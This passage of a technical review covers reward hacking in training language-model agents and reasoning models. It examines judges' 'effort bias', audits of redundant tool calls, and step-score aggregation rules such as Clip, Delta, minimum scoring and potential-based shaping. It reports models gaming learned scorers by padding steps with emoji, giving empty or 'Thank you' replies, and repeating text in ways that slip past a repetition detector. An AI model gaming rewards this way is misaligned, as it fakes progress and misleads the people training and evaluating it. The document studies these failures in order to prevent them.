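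The team balanced the pairs by length so that a scorer couldn't easily use length to pick the better run. In the 275 pairs where tools were irrelevant or missing, the better runs averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358. About 1,000 of those tokens are the tool description that both runs share, so the runs themselves averaged about 360 and 355. Averages this close rule out a large overall advantage in length, though the longer run may not be the better one in exactly half the pairs. The balancing worked less well for unsafe requests, where the worse runs averaged almost twice as many tokens as the better ones.

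On the tool-irrelevance pairs, accuracy ranged from 50.45%, about chance, for a small Llama judge to 75.55% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen-Plus, which scored highest on the whole benchmark, scored only 63.73% on these pairs. The reward models that output a single number ranged from about 55% to 67%.

These figures do not measure a preference for extra calls. The worse runs in this group have several kinds of flaw, including unjustified refusals, and the most common is a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. A judge could miss such a claim without favouring tool use.

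The evidence that judges favour extra steps comes from Wang and colleagues' reading of the judges' mistakes. They report that judges often mark down efficient, direct answers and reward unnecessary tool calls. They call this "effort bias" and suggest that the judges have learned to equate more tool use with being more helpful. They also found that judges tend to credit an agent for retrying after an error, even when it repeats the exact call that failed. Both findings are qualitative, and Wang and colleagues don't say how often either mistake occurred or which judges made it.

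A developer could measure the bias using pairs of runs that give the same direct answer, one with a needless tool call and one without. This would be the simplest case of the step-padding test, since the right number of calls is zero.

### Why two studies disagree about long runs

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. By contrast, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found in *Let's Think in Two Steps* that models that can read screenshots tended to be more accurate on longer runs when judging whether an agent had completed its task.

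Their clearest case is OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The figures below are averages over three judges with an ordinary prompt, except for the last row, which is the mean of the two rows above it.

| Steps in the run | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | Over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 54% | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| Accuracy of the judges | 71% | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| Successes they recognised | 97% | 97% | 89% | 67% |
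| Failures they recognised | 41% | 49% | 63% | 89% |
| Mean of the two recognition rates | 69% | 73% | 76% | 78% |

If $s$ is the share of runs that succeeded, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = s \cdot (\text{successes recognised}) + (1-s)\cdot(\text{failures recognised})$$

Among runs of over 30 steps, the success rate $s$ is 0.02, so accuracy depends almost entirely on recognising failures. A judge that labelled every such run a failure would score 98%, compared with 89% for the real judges.

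The last row of the table gives successes and failures equal weight, which removes the effect of the success rate. The rise from the shortest runs to the longest then shrinks from 18 points to 9. Even the 9-point rise is uncertain, because only about nine of the 435 judgments on the longest runs (2%) were of successful runs. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the same ordinary judges showed no rise, with accuracies of 68%, 61% and 65% from the shortest runs to the longest.

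Andrade and colleagues explain the OSWorld result in much the same way. A long run usually means the agent has drifted from its task, for instance by repeatedly opening irrelevant applications, which makes the failure easy to see. They caution that long runs by strong agents may be harder to judge.

The scorer gets much less help of this kind in Plan-RewardBench. Every pair contains one better run, so guessing gets 50% at any length. The worse run is often a near miss of similar length. A judge that compares pairs also has to read two long runs at once.

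The collapse above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs, though, because the longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens and only an input containing two runs could be longer than 32,000. The pattern is also different when results are grouped by number of turns. Average accuracy was 58.5% on runs of up to five turns, peaked at 68.3% between 16 and 20, and fell to 57.5% above 30. Above 30 turns, the language-model judges were still 65.8% accurate, while the reward models had dropped to 52.0%. When results were grouped by token count, the language-model judges' accuracy fell most steeply.

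Neither study shows whether judges favour padding. A judge can become less accurate on long runs because they are harder to follow, without preferring long or short runs. Andrade and colleagues also told their web and desktop judges not to worry about efficiency, so those judges had no reason to mark down a run that succeeded after many wasted steps.

### Auditing an agent's own runs

The step-padding test shows whether a judge would reward useless steps, but a developer has to go through an agent's runs call by call to count the useless steps it actually takes.

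Before designing a reward that penalises agents for tool calls, Ye, Yao and colleagues (*CARE-PO*, 2026) collected 221 runs by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take many steps and several tools to answer. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, examined each call and marked it as removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

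Of the 221 runs, 183 (82.8%) contained at least one removable call, and those runs averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. Ye and colleagues sorted the waste into three forms by how it affected the run. A run can contain more than one form, so the shares in this table overlap.

| Form | What happens | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
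| No new information | Aimless searches, repeated confirmation of a settled fact, or one lookup split into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | The tool, arguments and result closely match an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | The agent ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one run, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. The link to the table the agent needed appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls without answering. Another run was much like the padded one in the film example. The agent found the right clinical trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call, then made 13 more calls before answering correctly. Seven of those calls were repeat searches for the same trial.

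The error rates do not show that repeated calls cause wrong answers, because hard questions can lead an agent both to repeat calls and to answer wrongly. The same confounding makes long runs look bad in general. The audit figures also do not show that a learned scorer caused the waste. Ye and colleagues note that the two model sizes had similar rates (85.7% and 80.2% of runs) and take this as a sign that the training objective is more to blame than either model's ability. That is plausible, but the two models belong to the same family and worked on the same questions with the same tools, any of which could also explain the similarity.

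#### How far to trust the labels

Repeated calls are the easiest to check, because a simple program can find them. Ye and colleagues count a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and both its arguments and its result overlap heavily with the earlier ones. They measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which for two sets of tokens $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

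The similarity must be at least 0.8 for the arguments and 0.9 for the results. In the film example, this rule would catch the two repeated searches and the two reopened pages. It would miss the searches for the director's other films, because nothing earlier in the run resembles them.

In a later, larger set of 7,964 calls, the rule flagged 1,307, and the judge agreed that 99.8% of those were removable. This suggests that the judge recognises obvious repetition. But the rule flagged only 16% of the calls, while the judge considered 61.0% of the original model's calls removable. Most of the other labels depend on the judge's opinion of what the agent needed.

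Hindsight can make those labels too harsh. A search that finds nothing is removable once the answer is known, but it may have been sensible to try. In the larger set, the judge's input even included the reference answer. Ye and colleagues also count further checks of a fact as waste once the agent has enough information, though a user might well want a second source for an important figure. The 68.0% is therefore a better measure of how many calls a well-informed agent could have avoided than of how many were unreasonable when the agent made them.

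A developer can test the auditing judge with the same insertion method, by adding useless calls to clean runs. The share of added calls that the judge marks as removable measures how much padding it catches, and the share of original calls that it marks is its false alarm rate. A stricter check is to delete the marked calls from a run, have the agent rewrite its answer from what remains, and see whether the answer is still correct and well supported.

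### How people weigh tool calls against questions

An audit that only counts calls treats every extra action alike, but a user may hardly notice an extra database lookup and be annoyed by an extra question. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *RideWay* for agents that book rides in Chinese. They had 24 models attempt 58 tasks with a simulated user, and a panel of three judge models decided which runs had succeeded. Human annotators then compared two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one. They read the full transcripts but didn't see message or tool-call counts.

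Some tasks need more work than others, so the team had people do each task themselves and used their median numbers of tool calls and messages as a reference. Only effort beyond the reference counts as excess. With $e_{\text{tool}}$ for excess tool calls and $e_{\text{msg}}$ for excess messages to the user, which include questions, the cost of a successful run is

$$C = 0.1235\,e_{\text{tool}} + 0.2448\,e_{\text{msg}}$$

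The run's efficiency score is $e^{-C}$, and a failed run scores zero. Han and colleagues fitted the two weights to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the difference in $C$ between the two runs. The weight on an extra message is about twice the weight on an extra tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.0 times.

If these weights applied to the film example, the six useless calls would add a penalty of 0.74 and reduce the run's score from 1 to 0.48. Three unnecessary questions to the user would add almost the same penalty. The formula predicts that people would prefer the short run to the padded one about 68% of the time.

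Of the 496 successful runs in the comparisons, about 71% had excess tool calls and 66% had excess messages. One agent made five searches based on wrong guesses before using the destination the user had given. Another asked about the same address three times after the user had twice told it to handle the matter. The model with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth for efficiency, mainly because it made extra tool calls.

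Han and colleagues then tested the formula on new tasks. It predicted the annotator's choice in 90.6% of the 53 pairs whose runs differed in excess messages, but did little better than chance when the difference was three messages or fewer. It was right in half of the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, where annotators chose the run with fewer calls as often as the run with more.

Noise alone does not explain this even split, because a second annotator who judged 23 pairs of this kind agreed with the original choice in 78.3% of them. The formula agreed with the two annotators in only 52.2% and 60.9%. People were evidently responding to something that a count of calls leaves out, most likely whether a call checked something the user cared about. The samples are small, most of the votes came from one annotator, and preferences about ride-hailing in China may not carry over to other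 work. But a judge that sometimes prefers the run with more tool calls may be agreeing with people, so a step-padding test is fair only if the inserted calls are clearly useless.

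## Combining step scores without paying for extra steps

A process reward model scores each step, but training usually needs a single value for the whole run. Adding up the step scores can favor long or short runs even when every individual score is reasonable.

In the film example, suppose a process reward model gives each of the three useful calls 0.9 and each of the six redundant ones 0.7. It has ranked the calls correctly, but the short run totals 2.7 and the padded run 6.9, so training on the total favours padding. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, the useful calls score −0.1 each and the redundant ones −0.3. The ranking of the calls is unchanged, but the short run now has the higher total, at −0.3 against −2.1 for the padded run.

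### How a constant changes the ranking

If a run has $T$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, subtracting a constant $c$ from each gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - cT$$

The constant is subtracted from each step's score, so an extra step raises the total whenever its score is above $c$. In the example, padding raises the total if $c$ is below 0.7. Setting $c$ to 1 has the opposite drawback, because even a useful call then lowers the total by 0.1. The run that stops after two calls and guesses wrongly totals −0.2, which is higher than the short run's −0.3. A constant between 0.7 and 0.9 would reward useful calls and penalize redundant ones, but real scores for the two kinds of call overlap, so there may be no value that separates them.

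The training data may not determine the constant either. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained one version of a step scorer on pairs of actions that an agent could take at the same point in a run. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(Q(s, a_1) - Q(s, a_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is the record so far, $a_1$ is the better action, $a_2$ is the worse one and $Q$ is the score. As with scores for whole responses, adding a constant to both leaves the loss unchanged. But when a developer adds up step scores, a three-step run gets the constant three times and a nine-step run nine times. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, does not remove the difference. Choudhury's own method avoids the problem because it compares actions one turn at a time and never adds up their scores.

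The developer could determine the constant by fitting the sum of the step scores to comparisons between whole runs of different lengths. But the constant would then reflect any preference the annotators have for longer runs.

Some scorers have a fixed zero point for reasons unrelated to padding. For example, a scorer that estimates the probability that a step is correct always gives a number between 0 and 1. When these scores are summed, every step adds to the total, even one that is almost certainly wrong according to its score.

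### Rewards with only one sign

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) clearly describes this effect in simulated control tasks where agents learn by imitating an expert. It credits a 1999 paper on reward design with describing the same looping behaviour earlier. The reward comes from a learned classifier, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert. The agent gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's.

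One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and another is $\log D$, which is never positive. The standard algorithms implicitly gave a reward of zero once a run had ended. An agent trained with the first reward therefore has a reason to keep going, because finishing means giving up further reward. The second reward gives the agent a reason to stop, because each extra step lowers its total. This is unhelpful when the goal is to last longer, as in keeping a robot upright.

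Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task with two locations and a goal. The expert moves from the first location to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent returns from the second location to the first once before finishing. It gets almost no reward for going back, because the expert never does that, but it can then collect the reward for the first move again. In their example, the reward is 0.30 for the first move and 0.477 for the final move, and rewards are discounted by 1% per step. The expert's total is 0.77 and the looping agent's is 1.06. The loop would stop increasing the total only if the first move's reward were less than about 2% of the final move's.

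The sign of the reward alone can teach an agent a lot. When Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, a simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the constant positive reward taught it to stay up. But on robot-arm tasks that the agent should finish quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

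Their solution is to learn a reward for having finished. If $r_{\text{end}}$ is that reward, $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the final action and $\gamma$ is the discount per step, the return from the final action onwards is

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{end}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{end}}$$

The agent now keeps collecting reward after it finishes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward, including $r_{\text{end}}$, raises the discounted return of every run by $c/(1-\gamma)$ no matter how early the run ends, so the constant no longer affects which run is best. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

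### Repeated steps in written mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in language models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained small Qwen models to write solutions to mathematics problems. The reward combined a plain check, worth 5 points for a correct final answer, with the sum of the scores from a learned process reward model.

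The team labeled steps for that model by having another model continue each partial solution eight times. They counted a step as correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. A pointless step can easily pass this test because the problem is still solvable after it.

During training the number of steps rose sharply, and the model began to add steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. In one solution the scorer gave the opening steps more than 0.9 and some of the later, meaningless ones between 0.12 and 0.20. The scorer evidently distinguished the poor steps from the good ones, but it still gave the poor ones positive scores, and the solution's return reached 146, compared with the 5 points available for a correct answer.

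The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.9% of the competition problems in MATH before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With the step scores added, it solved only 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

#### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and then caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

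No step can now receive a positive reward, so adding steps can't raise the total. With the threshold $\eta$ at 0.8, the useful calls in the film example get 0 and the redundant ones get −0.1, so the two runs total 0 and −0.6. If the threshold is 0.7 or lower, all the calls get 0 and the runs tie. Above 0.9, useful calls get negative rewards and the agent again has a reason to stop early.

The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's. In a solution with $K$ steps, the second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last gets nothing, because the correctness check already covers it. The sum is

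$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} + 0 = r_1$$

Everything cancels except the first score. Likewise, summing from any later step $k$ except the last leaves $r_k$. Training therefore credits each step with its own score and the correctness of the final answer, and the model can't increase that credit by adding more steps afterwards. In the film example both runs total 0.9, so Delta no longer rewards the six useless calls, but it doesn't penalize them either.

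Each repair stopped the collapse. The small model solved 30.3% of the problems with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The benefit of the step scores is less clear. Across six models, training with both repairs changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points relative to training on correctness alone, when each model gave its single most likely answer. The gains were somewhat larger, between 0.4 and 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random.

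### Valuing a run by its worst step

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often score each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the same rule to training, in a method called PURE. If $w$ is the worst of a solution's $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

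The steps before the worst one share responsibility because they led up to it, and nothing after it can change the minimum. In practice the team approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get most of the weight, and as $\tau$ approaches zero only the lowest one counts. The rest of the training code can then add up the weighted scores as usual. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the team's setting, the short run in the film example totals 0.90 and the padded run 0.71. The first redundant call causes most of that drop, and further calls with the same score lower the total very little.

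Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human labels of mathematical steps and used it to train three Qwen models. When they summed the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. The model had learned to write introductory thinking, which earned high scores, without solving the problem. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and needed about 30% as many as training on correctness alone to reach the same accuracy.

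The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 48.3% (the paper prints 49.3%) across the five benchmarks after training on step scores alone, the same as after training on a plain correctness check. It averaged 53.3% after training on a mixture that used step scores throughout and added a correctness check on a tenth of the problems. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, but the mixture also had the best average for the other two models.

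#### The hacks that remained

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used step scores alone, the model eventually learned to give an empty reply or an irrelevant one such as "Thank you." The process reward model works from left to right and scores each step without information about whether another follows, so a harmless remark gets a high score. In one run, this began around training step 270, when correctness fell sharply while the learned reward kept rising. The correctness check on a tenth of the problems prevented this reward hacking.

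A different hack came from how Cheng and colleagues calculated advantages. One version of the training subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other solutions in the group, from every step. This again penalized each additional step, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. The team fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps, using the maximum length allowed for any solution.

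Padding also came back in a run that combined a correctness check with double-strength step scores. At training step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the correctness reward from solutions flagged by a repetition detector made little difference, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

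In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with a different scorer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. When that score was the lowest Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to any step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

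In a second run they used another scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, and took the score at the last step as the value of the solution. The model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The experiments show that a learned step score can approach its maximum without any progress on the task. But accuracy was close to zero from the start in both runs, so they are weak evidence of how much harm such training would do to a more capable model.

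### Shaping that leaves the best run unchanged

Potential-based shaping takes a stricter approach. The developer defines a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising the situation $s$ is, and rewards each step for the change:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the sum over a run is the final potential minus the starting potential. The developer sets the final potential to zero, so the sum is the same for every run on the same task.

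In the film example, the potential could be the number of needed facts the agent has found. Each useful call earns 1 point, a repeated search earns 0, and the final step subtracts the 3 points. The agent gets immediate feedback about which calls helped, but the total doesn't depend on how many calls it makes.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to step scores that don't come from a potential. Their simpler method subtracts the run's average score from each step's score, so the shaping rewards add up to zero. In the padded run the average is 0.77, which leaves each useful call with +0.13 and each redundant one with −0.07. Their second method lowers the reward for runs with wrong answers and raises it for runs with right ones, where needed to keep the step scores from changing which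 runs are best.

They tested both on about 84,000 existing samples of written reasoning on general-knowledge questions. The data included a label of +1 or −1 for each line and recorded whether each final answer was correct. When they added the line labels to the correctness reward, 44.8% of all samples had the right answer but a total below the highest for their question, though the highest-scoring sample was often also correct. Of all samples, 3.2% had the highest total and a wrong answer, and 7.4% had the highest total and a right answer.

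Delta reduced the first figure to 0.6% but raised the second, the share of wrong answers with the top total, to 13.5%. This is probably because Delta's total still includes the first step's score, which the model controls. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer with a good first step totals 1, more than the 0 for a right answer with a bad first step. Gao and colleagues made a correct answer worth 5 and kept step scores between 0 and 1, so the first step's score could not have outweighed correctness in their training.

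Both methods from Forbes and colleagues brought the two error rates to zero, as their proofs imply. The researchers did not train a model. They describe the reasoning that step scores encourage as particularly long but don't report lengths, so their study is better evidence about wrong answers than about padding.

The guarantee also has a practical drawback. Basic GRPO uses only a run's total reward, so shaping rewards that add up to the same amount for every run have no effect. They can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately, for instance by using the rewards that come after that step.

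### Comparing the rules on one example

The table applies each rule to the film example, including the run that makes two useful calls and then guesses wrongly. The totals include only the step scores, not any reward for a correct answer. The last row sets the potential to zero at the start and after the end of each run.

| Rule | Three calls, correct | Nine calls, correct | Two calls, wrong guess |
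|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Sum after subtracting 1 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain sum ranks the correct three-call run above the run that gave up and guessed wrong, but it ranks the padded run higher still. The other rules either score the first two equally or score the wrong guess higher. This helps explain why models trained on the minimum step score alone wrote almost nothing, and why a small number of correctness checks helped so much.

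An agent can also exploit the boundaries between steps. If the step scores are positive and added together, it can split one search into three and collect three rewards. If the scores are negative, it gains by merging steps. It also gains by merging when the scores are probabilities multiplied together, because each additional probability below one lowers the product. In written mathematics, the model decides where a step ends. Tool calls have firmer boundaries, but an agent can still split one lookup into several, as Ye and colleagues found in their audit, or put several queries into one call if the tool allows it.

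Averaging step scores rewards an agent for adding easy steps, because they dilute a weak one. If one of three necessary calls scores 0.4 and the other two average 0.9, the mean is 0.73. Adding six trivial calls that each score 0.9 raises it to 0.84. Gao and colleagues tested averaging by repeating the last sentence of a correct solution, and with enough repetitions the padded version had the higher mean. A fixed penalty for each step failed the same test.

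When a run is scored by its minimum step score, an extra step that scores above the worst one has no effect. In the same run with a 0.4, six redundant calls at 0.7 would not change the score. The agent could also merge its weakest step with a strong one, hoping the merged step scores higher, or leave out a necessary step that might score low.

Under potential-based shaping, splitting or merging steps doesn't change the total shaping reward, which depends only on the start and end states. But the method also doesn't change which behavior the original reward favors. If that reward only checks correctness, padding has no effect on the score. If it comes from a judge that gives long runs higher scores, padding still raises the score. A developer who wants shorter runs also needs an explicit penalty for effort.

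### Length bias inside a single step

These rules deal with the number of steps, but a scorer can also favour wordier steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps in mathematical solutions without changing their meaning, by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely. A process reward model gave the longer versions higher scores.

Their correction adds a second network, the bias estimator, which learns the part of the score that comes from length. Its input contains random noise, to discourage it from relying on the meaning of the step. If $r(x)$ is the original score of step $x$, $b$ is the estimator's output and $\ell(x)$ is the length in tokens, the corrected score is

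$$r^{*}(x) = r(x)\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

The first term predicts correctness but still includes the effect of length. The second subtracts an estimate of the score that length alone would produce, scaled by $c$. The third penalizes each token directly, as a safeguard on very long steps where the estimate may be unreliable.

The full method trains both networks jointly on three objectives. The first trains $r(x)\,\sigma(b)$ to predict whether the step is correct. The second penalises the squared correlation between $r$ and length, and the third rewards the squared correlation between $b$ and length. This should move length information out of the scorer and into the estimator, where the formula can subtract it. A developer can also train the estimator alone and leave an existing process reward model unchanged.

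Zheng and colleagues tested the correction by using it to choose the best of 16 solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. The direct penalty alone shortened solutions by 10% and barely changed accuracy. The other two parts alone raised accuracy to 60.7% and shortened solutions by 17%, so most of the accuracy gain came from the learned correction. Corrections designed for response-level reward models did less well in this test. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, training with the corrected scorer also produced a more accurate model with shorter answers.

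Tiwari and colleagues found much less bias when they made solutions more verbose. The average score changed by −0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and −0.03 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different edits and mostly different scorers, so both results may be right. Zheng and colleagues did apply their correction to a Qwen2.5-Math scorer, and on one benchmark the chosen solutions became 44% shorter while accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. But the correction penalizes tokens directly, so the shorter solutions don't prove that the original scorer favoured length.

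The length correction does not control the number of steps. It could even reward splitting steps if a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the method Zheng and colleagues used. Two 50-token steps each receive half the length penalty of one 100-token step, so dividing the lowest-scoring step in two could raise the minimum without shortening the solution.

### Step scorers for agents that act

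The language-model experiments described so far in this section involve only written reasoning, mostly mathematics. The robots in the imitation study acted, but they weren't language models. Two studies, Choudhury's and one on a tool-call reward model, trained language models that act on an environment or call tools.

Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The scorer, AgentPRM, estimates how likely an action is to lead to success, based on the outcomes of earlier runs that took the same action in the same situation. The agent learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each turn, so a longer run doesn't earn a higher total score. Over three rounds of training the scorer and then the agent, success on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%, and the average number of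 actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7.

The agent could still hack the scorer. In one run, with a scorer trained on 10,000 earlier runs, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% while the learned score kept rising. Choudhury tried training several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once hacking began, but they all rose together. The paper gives no action counts for this run, so the result isn't evidence that the agent was padding. It does show that a step scorer can be unsafe to optimise even when its scores aren't summed.

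*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the number of calls easier to follow. Its agents answered questions with a search engine or solved mathematics problems by running code. The reward combined a plain check of the final answer with a learned score between 0 and 1 for each tool call. The scorer was trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, which marked a call as good only if it was necessary and the agent had made it well.

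The necessity label addresses padding directly because it marks redundant calls for a low score. The agent performed worst when the team used only quality labels, which the team attributes to excessive tool use. Using only necessity labels reduced the number of calls but may have made each call less useful. Human reviewers put the accuracy of each kind of label at 89% in a sample of 100 runs. However, one example in the labelling instructions treats running a second program to check a calculation as unnecessary, and some users would want that check.

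The same scorer could push the agent towards more calls or fewer, depending on how training used its scores. Under PPO, where each call's positive score was added directly to the reward, Ma and colleagues found that giving the scores a large weight overemphasised tool use. Under GRPO, they first normalised the scores of all calls in a group together. Later calls tend to score lower because earlier mistakes carry over. They therefore usually fell below the group's average and became penalties, so the agent learned to make fewer calls.

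They solved this by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. A fourth call then earns a positive reward if it is better than the usual fourth call, even if first calls generally score higher. Average accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. The agent made 2.72 calls per question instead of 2.36, although the paper is inconsistent about whether those counts come from GRPO or PPO.

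With this change, the learned scores improved average accuracy by one to two points over training on answers alone, without a significant increase in tool calls. However, the agent had little room to pad. It could make at most five searches per question, and under PPO each call could add no more than 0.05 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Calls could therefore add at most 0.25 in total, and the experiments don't show what the agent would have done with a larger budget.

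## Writing rubrics and tool-use rewards that do not pay for volume

An agent can't add items to a rubric in the way it can add steps to a run, but it can write more in the hope of satisfying more of the items already there. As Shan and Shao explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a rubric reward can be a weighted sum of the scores on individual criteria. Divided by the total weight, it is

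$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and in the simplest version $s_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Most rubric criteria give a point if the output contains a particular thing, so adding text can gain the point and seldom loses it. Added text can lose points on criteria that require something to be absent, such as "makes no false statement", but there are usually few of these.

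### A rubric with ten items

Suppose a parent asks a model what to do about a three-week-old baby with a fever. A fever at that age needs urgent medical care, so that advice matters most. The rubric below has nine presence items and one absence item, each worth one point. The short answer contains the advice to go to the emergency department, while the long one covers nearly everything else and gets a fact wrong.

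| Item | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the parent to get emergency care now | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Explains how to take the temperature | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Gives the temperature that counts as a fever | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Mentions feeding and fluids | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Mentions light clothing | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Warns against giving medicine without advice | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 1 | 1 |
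| 8. Names possible causes | 0 | 1 |
| 9. Suggests what to write down for the doctor | 0 | 1 |
| 10. Makes no false statement | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The long answer scores twice as high even though it omits the advice that matters. If each further statement has a 20% chance of satisfying a new item and a 5% chance of introducing the first error, it adds 0.015 to the score on average. Once an answer contains an error, it has already lost credit for item 10 and later errors don't lower the score, so the average gain rises to 0.02.

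An answer earns no more reward from presence items once it has satisfied all of them. But a model trained without access to the rubric can't detect that point, so its safest strategy is to cover every topic the rubric might list.

Rubrics for agents can reward activity in the same way. An item such as "consults a second source" rewards a tool call even when the first source left no doubt. A judge with the effort bias described earlier may credit needless calls even without such an item.

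### Rubric graders and rubric-free judges disagree

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The learned reward came from a judge model that applied a rubric specific to each question. In each subject, the team trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with a panel of three frontier models that were not used in training.

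The weak judge gave many undeserved points. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the items that the weak judge newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, about a fifth of the mistaken credits went to answers that touched on the right topic without making the specific claim. This kind of error rewards volume even more, because an extra sentence can earn the point just by mentioning the topic.

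Medical answers still grew to 2.8 times their original length with the stronger judge, compared with 4.1 times with the weak one. Using the rubric, the panel preferred answers from the stronger-judge run to those of the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

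When the panel judged without the rubric, its instructions asked for a conciseness score and said that a long list with several errors should rank below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but by favoring brevity they probably made the reversal larger.

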